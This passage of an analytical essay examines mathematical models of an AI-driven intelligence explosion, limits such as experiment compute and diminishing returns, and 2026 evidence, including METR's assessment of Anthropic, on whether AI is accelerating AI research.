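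Modellers often use past growth rates to judge which case applies. For technology to grow at a constant rate in Jones's equation, the growing number of researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This happens when *A* grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as *L*. If research effort grew by 10 per cent a year and efficiency by 14 per cent, *λ*/*β* is 1.4 and *r* is above 1. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional way to infer whether the loop would explode. Using a rough calibration of this kind, Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop was still too weak in 2026 to sustain its own acceleration.

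The ratio shows whether *r* is above 1, but not by how much. Exponents of 0.7 and 0.5 give a ratio of 1.4, and so do exponents of 0.07 and 0.05, but the second pair makes *r* only 1.02. In the worked case, the singularity then comes at time 50 instead of time 5. The inference also assumes that additional AI researchers would contribute as much as additional human researchers did. Many copies of one system working at once might duplicate one another's work more than people do, which would lower *λ*.

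Computing power need not stay constant either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two further channels to the loop: advances in one field of research help other fields, and higher economic output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research combined with 5 per cent automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

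### Solomonoff's model of 1985

Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, built such a loop four decades earlier. He imagined that machines with near-human ability in computer science join a fixed community of human computer scientists. Let *c* be the effective size of the combined community, with the human part equal to 1, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. With *a* as a constant, his two assumptions are:

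*dc/dt = Rx*

*d(ln x)/dt = ac*

In the first equation, the machine part of the community grows at the rate of spending, *R*, multiplied by what each dollar buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set *a* so that human scientists alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. Once the machines match the humans and the community is twice as large, the cost halves every two years. Combining the equations gives:

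*dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2*

Because the speed of growth depends on the square of *c*, the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive amount of spending. Solomonoff put this "infinity point" 4.62 years away if one year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community (*R* = 1). With a tenth of the spending, it was 11.11 years away, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because the growing community keeps making computing cheaper.

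These short times depend on an optimistic second equation. In Jones's terms, it sets *λ* to 1 and *β* to 0, which means that researchers never duplicate work and ideas never become harder to find. Thorstad's point about the growing research effort behind transistors applies to the second assumption.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) describes an early version of his model in which humans add to the world's knowledge at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more. Each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. Knowledge grows linearly at first, then roughly exponentially, and then reaches a singularity. Moravec thought the multiplying assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker versions. Growth was exponential when computing power rose in proportion to knowledge, but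 reached a singularity when computing power rose with the square of knowledge. He had expected no singularity for exponents between one and two, but found that it began somewhere in that range.

### Growth that outruns every exponential but stays finite

Under the power law, all growth faster than exponential leads to infinity, because any *r* above 1 produces a singularity. Ord shows that this is a feature of the chosen formula. He replaces *kA^r* with any function of capability, so that *dA/dt = f(A)*. At speed *f(A)*, climbing a small step *dA* takes a time of *dA/f(A)*. Adding up these times over the whole climb, from the starting level to infinity, gives the date of the singularity:

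*T = ∫ dA/f(A)*

Capability becomes infinite at time *T* if the integral is finite, and there is no singularity if the integral is infinite. The test requires *f(A)* to stay above zero, because capability would stop growing if *f(A)* reached zero. For *f(A) = A^1.2*, starting at 1, the integral is 5, as in the table. For *f(A) = A*, which gives exponential growth, the integral is infinite.

The function *f(A) = A log A*, where log is the natural logarithm, falls between these two cases. The growth rate is log *A*, which rises without limit, so capability eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral is infinite, so capability remains finite at every date. The result is doubly exponential growth, which Kurzweil describes.

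Moravec had found the same behaviour in 2003 with *A*(1 + log *A*), which can start at *A* = 1 like the cases in the table. At time 4 it gives about 2 × 10^23, compared with 3,125 for *r* = 1.2, and at time 5 it gives about 10^64. The *r* = 1.2 curve, which becomes infinite at time 5, catches up only within the last trillionth of a time unit before then. Whether a process has a singularity is therefore a very poor guide to how fast it would be, compared with another, over the range that concerns people.

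This function also shows that a measured elasticity proves little. Its elasticity starts at 2 and falls towards 1 without reaching it, so the process would count as self-sustaining acceleration at every level but never as an explosion in the sense that Cunningham and colleagues use. Conversely, an elasticity below 1 over some range does not exclude a singularity, because faster growth later could still produce one. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, and the growth rate kept rising by 10 points a month, capability would stay finite at every date. Many readers of the economic models would nonetheless expect hyperbolic growth from the first three months' figures.

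Growth of the *A* log *A* type could arise if there are *A* AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log *A*, because each benefits a little from the others' work. Kurzweil argued similarly in a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec, which Sandberg quotes. He thought that doubling the number of internet users did not double the internet's value to him, and that its value to each user rose only logarithmically. Ord accepts that this kind of growth occupies a narrow range, and that duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily push a real process out of it. He would have treated it as a footnote if the equations had included the time each round of improvement takes.

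### Generation time

In a differential equation, every improvement feeds back immediately. In practice, people or machines have to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

If every cycle takes equally long, capability cannot become infinite, however large the gains are, because only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, if capability starts at 2 and each cycle adds the square of the current level, capability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the first four cycles. The solution to the corresponding differential equation, *dA/dt = A²*, becomes infinite halfway through the first cycle, because in that equation the system benefits from improvements before they are finished.

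A singularity is still possible if the cycles shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period, which Ord calls the Zeno condition, and if the gains eventually add up to more than any fixed level. Both conditions are necessary. The machines whose gains halve each time never pass 120, however short the cycles become. The slower series of gains 10, 5, 3.33 and so on adds up without limit, so it would produce a singularity if the cycles shortened fast enough.

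Suppose each cycle doubles capability, and the cycles take 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5, and so on. The total time approaches 24 months, so the model has a singularity at month 24. Ord gives a similar example based on Solomonoff's model, in which the first doubling takes two years and the singularity occurs after four.

Now suppose that no cycle can take less than a month. The first four cycles end after 22.5 months, when capability is 16 times its starting level. The fifth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later cycle, so capability grows exponentially from then on, doubling every month. At month 24, when the first model reached infinity, capability is 32 times its starting level. Growth is still very fast, because doubling every month multiplies capability by 4,096 in a year.

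Doubling times alone would not show which of these processes was under way. Suppose instead that every cycle takes 12 months, and that successive cycles multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. A fourfold gain is two doublings, so the average doubling time in that year is six months. The averages for the four years are therefore 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, the same numbers as before. But at month 24 capability is only eight times its starting level, and no singularity occurs at any later date. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

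He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and designing a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks, in seconds. But these rapid redesigns improve only a small part of the system, and they would probably soon stop producing improvements unless the underlying model also changed.

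If there is a minimum cycle time and each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor, Ord expects progress to pass through four phases. Growth is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. It becomes faster than exponential as AI takes over more of the work and the cycles shorten. Once the cycles cannot get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off as capability nears some limit. If each cycle instead brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth would remain faster than exponential even with a minimum cycle time.

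The argument from generation time is strong evidence against a true singularity, but it gives little reason to expect manageable progress. Ord points out that a loop making research ten times faster would produce a decade of human-paced progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

### Efficiency, intelligence and infinity

In the model where *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, rising efficiency lets the same computers run more AI researchers, but each researcher remains as capable as before. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Good's argument was about machines cleverer than their designers, which the equation doesn't include. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence and would presumably do so when that helped more. This is reasonable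 as long as AI can already do all the research, as the model assumes.

Modellers prefer efficiency to intelligence because it has a natural unit. A system that does the same work with half the computing power is twice as efficient. The choice of scale can decide whether growth looks exponential or linear, as with chess ratings. Ord found that whether there is a singularity depends less on this choice. If a quantity rises without limit as a certain date approaches, its logarithm does too, so both have a singularity on that date.

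Some other changes of scale do remove a singularity. If a system fails once in 100 tasks, later once in 1,000, and finally never, the average number of tasks between failures goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, but the success rate only goes from 99 to 99.9 to 100 per cent. Ord gives the same warning about the "time horizon", a popular measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that a system completes in half of its attempts. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

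Even unlimited efficiency might not bring general ability. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and performance may level off where no such check exists. Cunningham and colleagues similarly allow that progress could accelerate in the narrow skills that improve algorithms without accelerating as much in the broader skills that matter to the economy.

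Sandberg found few modellers, if any, who considered it plausible that capability itself would become infinite, and Ord was not sure that anyone working in the field believed it. Solomonoff warned in 1985 that infinities in science usually mean the equations stop being valid as the infinity approaches. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high", but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold within 11 years was very likely.

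Some growth theorists go further and reject any model in which knowledge starts from zero or becomes infinite at a finite date. Only *r* = 1 passes this test. In the worked case, knowledge becomes infinite at time 5 when *r* = 1.2, and when *r* = 0.8, tracing it backwards gives zero at time −5. Sandberg thinks the test is too strict, because a simplified model does not have to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also contains mathematical singularities, which physicists treat as signs of where the theory no longer applies. He would judge a growth model by how well it fits the past and present.

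He is right that a model can fail at its singularity and still be useful. With *r* = 1.2, capability passes 3,000 at time 4 and 300 million at time 4.9. If growth hit a limit only then, the model would have been accurate for almost the whole climb. But the date when capability becomes infinite in the model is a poor forecast of any particular event. It is only the latest time by which something missing from the equation, such as a shortage of chips or a minimum cycle time, must have started to limit growth.

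## Inputs that could limit the loop

In the models where AI systems take over research, AI labour is the only input. In practice, research also needs computing power for experiments, time to train AI models, data, human judgement and, in the longer run, new chips and buildings. If any of these grows much more slowly than the supply of AI labour, it can slow the loop.

Computing power for experiments is the most disputed of these inputs. To find out whether a new training method is better, a researcher has to train a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and 10 per cent on the final training of models. If the number of AI systems doing research rises a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, they will have far more ideas than they can test. These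 systems also run on chips, so adding more of them can reduce the number of experiments.

Training time would slow the loop because the largest models take months to train, however many researchers are waiting for the result. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model larger. Each cycle would then be shorter but produce a smaller gain.

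A shortage of data would limit how much better algorithms can improve models. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most apparent algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of text. Filtering probably gives only a one-time boost, but AI systems might be able to design new training exercises themselves.

Human judgement becomes a limit if machines can write code and run tests but cannot tell which questions are worth pursuing, because progress then depends on how quickly people can choose them. Physical construction matters once the existing chips are fully used, and political opposition as well as engineering problems can hold it up. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

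### How far thinking can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, a company with an elasticity of 2 will use 2 per cent more computing per employee, while a company with an elasticity of 0.5 will use 0.5 per cent more.

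Suppose that research output depends equally on thinking, *T*, and experiments, *E*. The standard formula, with *σ* as the elasticity of substitution, is:

*output = (½T^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

When *σ* is exactly 1, output is the square root of *T* × *E*. If both inputs start at 1 and only thinking increases, output rises as follows:

| Elasticity | Thinking × 10 | Thinking × 1,000 | Unlimited thinking |
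|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output. At 0.5, output can at most double, and a tenfold increase in thinking achieves most of that gain. The ceiling rises to more than 500 times the starting level at 0.9. A shortage of experiments could therefore rule out unlimited growth but still allow an enormous gain.

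The result also depends on the weight given to thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses American figures in which labour accounts for about 70 per cent of spending on research and development. With an elasticity of 1, a thousandfold increase in thinking raises output about 126-fold at a weight of 0.7, compared with 32-fold at a weight of 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how substitution affects the loop when AI can match human researchers and the number of chips is fixed. In the earlier notation, *λ* allows for duplicated work and *β* for ideas becoming harder to find, and the loop accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*. The same condition applies if the elasticity is above 1. If it is exactly 1, *λ* times the weight of thinking must be greater than *β*. The earlier example, with *λ* at 0.7 and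 *β* at 0.5, then no longer accelerates, because a weight of one half reduces 0.7 to 0.35. Even a weight of 0.7 gives only 0.49, just below 0.5.

If the elasticity is below 1, experiments limit research effort, and growth can become explosive only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

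### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and they measured how much the companies increased their computing per employee in response. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that thinking can easily replace computing.

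They then repeated the calculation, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models. A single calculation has become cheaper, but the largest models have grown so much that the price of an experiment near their size has risen faster than wages. The companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing, as if they could not do without such experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

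The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training computing at every company, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year implies a far larger share. The error would matter little if the true share had stayed constant, but both results could be distorted if it had changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second result could be badly wrong, because they in effect assumed that the number of large experiments never changed.

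The first result is also less secure than they suggest. They report that their checks all gave qualitatively similar results, but when they calculated the price of computing another way, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. The loop can explode at the higher value, but at the lower one the need for experiments will eventually hold it back.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper alternative would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would advance with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

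### Getting more from each experiment

Experiments could limit the loop, but Eth and Davidson argue that a large population of AI researchers would make better use of them. The AI researchers could find bugs before a run begins, choose the most promising ideas, analyse every result in depth and stop a run once they had their answer. They could also learn more from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient algorithms would also help, because an experiment of a given size would need fewer chips.

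This reply makes a large initial speed-up plausible, but to sustain an explosion, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at experimenting as the loop went on. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for how well small experiments can stand in for large ones, and if that factor is fixed, its size does not change the condition for an explosion. If AI researchers learned a hundred times as much from each experiment as people do, but never improved on that, research would jump ahead and then run into the same limit.

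Experiments that need less compute help only if their results still apply to the best current models. Suppose a new algorithm makes it possible to train a model of GPT-3's size on a laptop. Researchers could run thousands of such tests, but a test at the scale of the newest model would still occupy the same data centre for as long as before, because developers would have used the algorithm to make that model more capable. Nobody can be sure that small tests will continue to predict large-scale results for methods not yet invented.

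### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

Even with plenty of experiments, the loop could slow because ideas get harder to find. Researchers measure this by the returns to research, the ratio *λ*/*β* from Jones's equation, which is the number of times technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows (returns below 1). If each takes one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. Progress then accelerates (returns above 1), and software efficiency becomes infinite in their model after eight months.

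Returns to research appear to be far below 1 for the economy as a whole. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) compared research effort in the United States with total factor productivity, the output the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports from these data that productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of about 0.27, close to the 0.32 that Bloom et al. obtained by another method. At returns of 0.3, doubling productivity takes about ten times as much cumulative research.

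Erdil and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the same data and got about 0.25. But they found that research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 66 yearly data points gave only as much information about *λ* and *β* separately as three independent ones would. They could not even rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

Estimates for software have been higher. Erdil and colleagues used improvements to the chess program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024, and other researchers have used image recognition and language models. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) draws heavily on this earlier work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a new estimate and compares it with others, including two from 2025 by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

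| Field | Central estimate | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| AI software generally | none given | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |
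| AI software, with chips fixed | none given | 0.5–2 | Eth and Davidson |

Most of the ranges include 1, so they allow both an explosion and a slowdown. Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 also depends on judgement. They started from evidence about efficiency, then allowed for up to a doubling of the returns because other software improvements multiply the gains. They allowed for perhaps another doubling because AI systems acquire new abilities. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 because researchers made the past improvements while their supply of chips was growing fast.

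Some evidence supports that reduction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that algorithms for the initial training of language models improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Progress might therefore slow if computing power stopped growing. But researchers may have looked for methods that suit larger computers because they expected to have such computers, and with a fixed supply of chips they would look for different methods.

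Returns below 1 could still bring very fast progress. If software capacity is doubling every month when AI takes over the research, and the returns are 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but capacity still rises about thirtyfold in just under a year.

### When people still do part of the research

Treating research effort as a single quantity implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace an outstanding one. Tadepalli considers this implausible, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

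An intelligence explosion requires AI both to become more efficient and to learn new tasks fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient but learns few new tasks, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks. At that value, if people still have to do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output to only about six times what people could achieve alone. If they have to do a tenth, the limit is about 370 times. An explosion does not require AI to take over every task, as long as the human share keeps shrinking quickly enough. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing power has to cover more work, and progress slows for lack of AI labour.

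Tadepalli measured efficiency by comparing its growth, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in the staff of leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. This gives returns of 1.07, barely enough for acceleration. For capability, he used the growth of METR's time horizon and the lengths of 96 tasks in its tests. He assumed that the same pattern holds for AI research, so that each doubling of the horizon shifts about 60 per cent of the remaining human work to AI. He counted only the 46 per cent of horizon growth that earlier research attributes to better software, and got returns of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

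He then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of the runs. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, which would make an explosion less likely. His more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 per cent of the runs, but this assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI. If AI systems can work for weeks on a problem they are given but are poor at choosing problems, a longer time horizon overstates how much research they can take over.

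### Software alone, or chips and factories as well

A loop in software alone would probably be the fastest kind of explosion, because better programs can run on existing chips. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computing power needed to train one of the leading models of early 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If AI could do all the research, a company could therefore run a huge number of AI researchers without building more hardware. But algorithms may need ever larger computers to be useful, which would limit such a loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms stop adding to capability once they outgrow the computing power available for training, so further progress requires more chips.

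Including hardware makes the loop slower but potentially stronger. Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's estimate that the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, the figure was about five, though both figures may be somewhat too high. Thorstad observes that chip makers had to keep increasing their research, which is compatible with these numbers because chips improved faster than research spending grew. But new chips need factories and data centres need electricity, so each round takes much longer than changing a program.

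More capable AI also earns money that companies can spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening, although money raised on investors' expectations still funds more of the companies' spending than current revenue does. The supply of AI computing has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If a shortage of experiments stopped a software explosion, AI could still advance quickly as the supply of chips grew, for as long as investors, power companies and local communities allowed that growth.

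*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a further stage, an "industrial explosion", in which rapid growth spreads to industry and industrial expansion speeds up and stays fast. It says several years might pass between an increase in AI research effort and the resulting technology. That lag would delay the acceleration but not prevent it.

### Gains that stay narrow

The loop requires only the narrow capabilities used to improve algorithms, so it could keep accelerating while the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy lagged behind. For instance, a business strategy is much harder to check than a training program, and AI may have little data for learning what makes a strategy wise.

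In Cunningham and colleagues' model, broad abilities accelerate only if they keep responding strongly to better algorithms. Suppose the narrow loop has a total elasticity of 1.2, so that algorithms improve at a rising percentage rate, but each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms weakens the response of broad abilities by 0.3 per cent. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.2 gives 0.9, which is below 1, so broad abilities continue to improve but their growth rate falls. People might then see rapid advances in mathematics, programming and computational chemistry while AI improved only slowly at less self-contained work.

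The gap between narrow and broad abilities might not last. While trying to raise its benchmark scores, a narrow system could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release. AI systems could then learn many other kinds of work for which they had lacked data.

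## How strong the loop is in 2026

An AI system can do most of the work in a laboratory without making research much faster, because the work left to people takes as long as before. Research can also speed up once and then stay at its new pace, without continuing to accelerate. By November 2026 there was strong evidence that AI did much of the work at the leading companies and fairly good evidence that research at one of them had sped up, but nobody had shown that the acceleration would sustain itself.

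### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most figures, including some in a prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, which it amended on 2 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company stated that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day from July to September as in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic count, in which lines per engineer had risen only about eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. If the company counted code the same way both times, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in roughly one quarter. But code volume is a poor measure of research, because an AI system can write long programs for experiments that nobody would have bothered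 to run before.

Anthropic also estimated how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was under 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. This comes closer to what matters for the loop than a count of code, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks while people set the priorities. The company is now working towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

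AI systems seem to be much better at some parts of research than at others. In tests that the companies published with their models, the systems generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they solved few of the complex debugging problems. Anthropic also compared how well Claude and human researchers decide what to do next in an AI research project. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This is some evidence of research judgement, which many people expect machines to acquire last, but it comes from the company that sells the model.

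Outside researchers have found more weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another in which AI systems showed poor judgement and made mistakes in carrying out their plans. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show how a company could truthfully report that AI did nearly all the work on a project that produced nothing its researchers would accept.

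### Whether research has become faster

METR's time horizons were for a while the best-known evidence of faster progress. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it added longer tasks to the test and removed flawed ones, and the trend came out much steeper. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the new rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

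A steeper trend can have causes other than AI speeding up AI research. The post attributed much of it to companies spending far more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once this training made up a sizeable share of computing spending. The time horizon could not settle the matter. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level.

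METR then tried a more direct method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier rate.

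The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one way of analysing the data, and other ways gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

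The finding also applies only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani reported METR's warning that progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, might not have sped up as much. Cunningham and colleagues had described this gap between narrow and broad abilities in theory.

The technology writer Ramez Naam had objected in September that AI had raised the level of capability but not the rate at which it improves. Suppose scores rise by 10 points a year, jump by 8 when one unusually good model comes out, and then keep rising by 10 a year. Every later model scores 8 points higher than the old trend predicted, but progress is no faster than before. Anyone who measured the rate over the year of the jump would get 18 points and conclude that the rate had nearly doubled.

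In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone could make this case from publicly released models alone, since they show a jump at Claude Mythos but could have progressed at the same rate before and after it. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. METR had access to three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026, and including the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This is a good answer to Naam, since a single jump would not explain why several later models kept moving further from the old trend. But it depends on about a year of data and on scores for models that outsiders cannot test. METR's lowest estimate, 1.1, would mean there was hardly any acceleration.

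If progress did speed up, AI was not necessarily the cause. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. On a simple reading of these figures, if progress rose to 1.9 times its old rate, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Progress without AI would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI made it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

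The most serious weakness is that outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have given other developers a way to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but thought it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

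### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which the company reaches when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In September the company had found no sustained twofold acceleration. In its prospectus of 2 November, it said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus again to say that it had done so.

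That determination is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a forecast that research will soon go twice as fast does not independently confirm that it already does. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

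In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's commercial interests could lead it to overstate or understate the loop's strength. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan the company presented to investors, so it had reason to make the loop look strong. But announcing that it had crossed a safety threshold could bring demands that it slow down.

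### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even if research does go twice as fast, it might stay at that speed. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made the most explicit attempt to estimate whether it would keep accelerating. Their condition is that the strengths of the feedback loops add up to more than 1. To compare it with data, they rearranged it into a product of three quantities:

*return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1*

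Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been roughly tripling every year. To estimate how efficiency affects capability, they compared the ECI scores of many models with the computing power used to train them, and assumed that better algorithms help as much as more computing power does. On that basis, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points.

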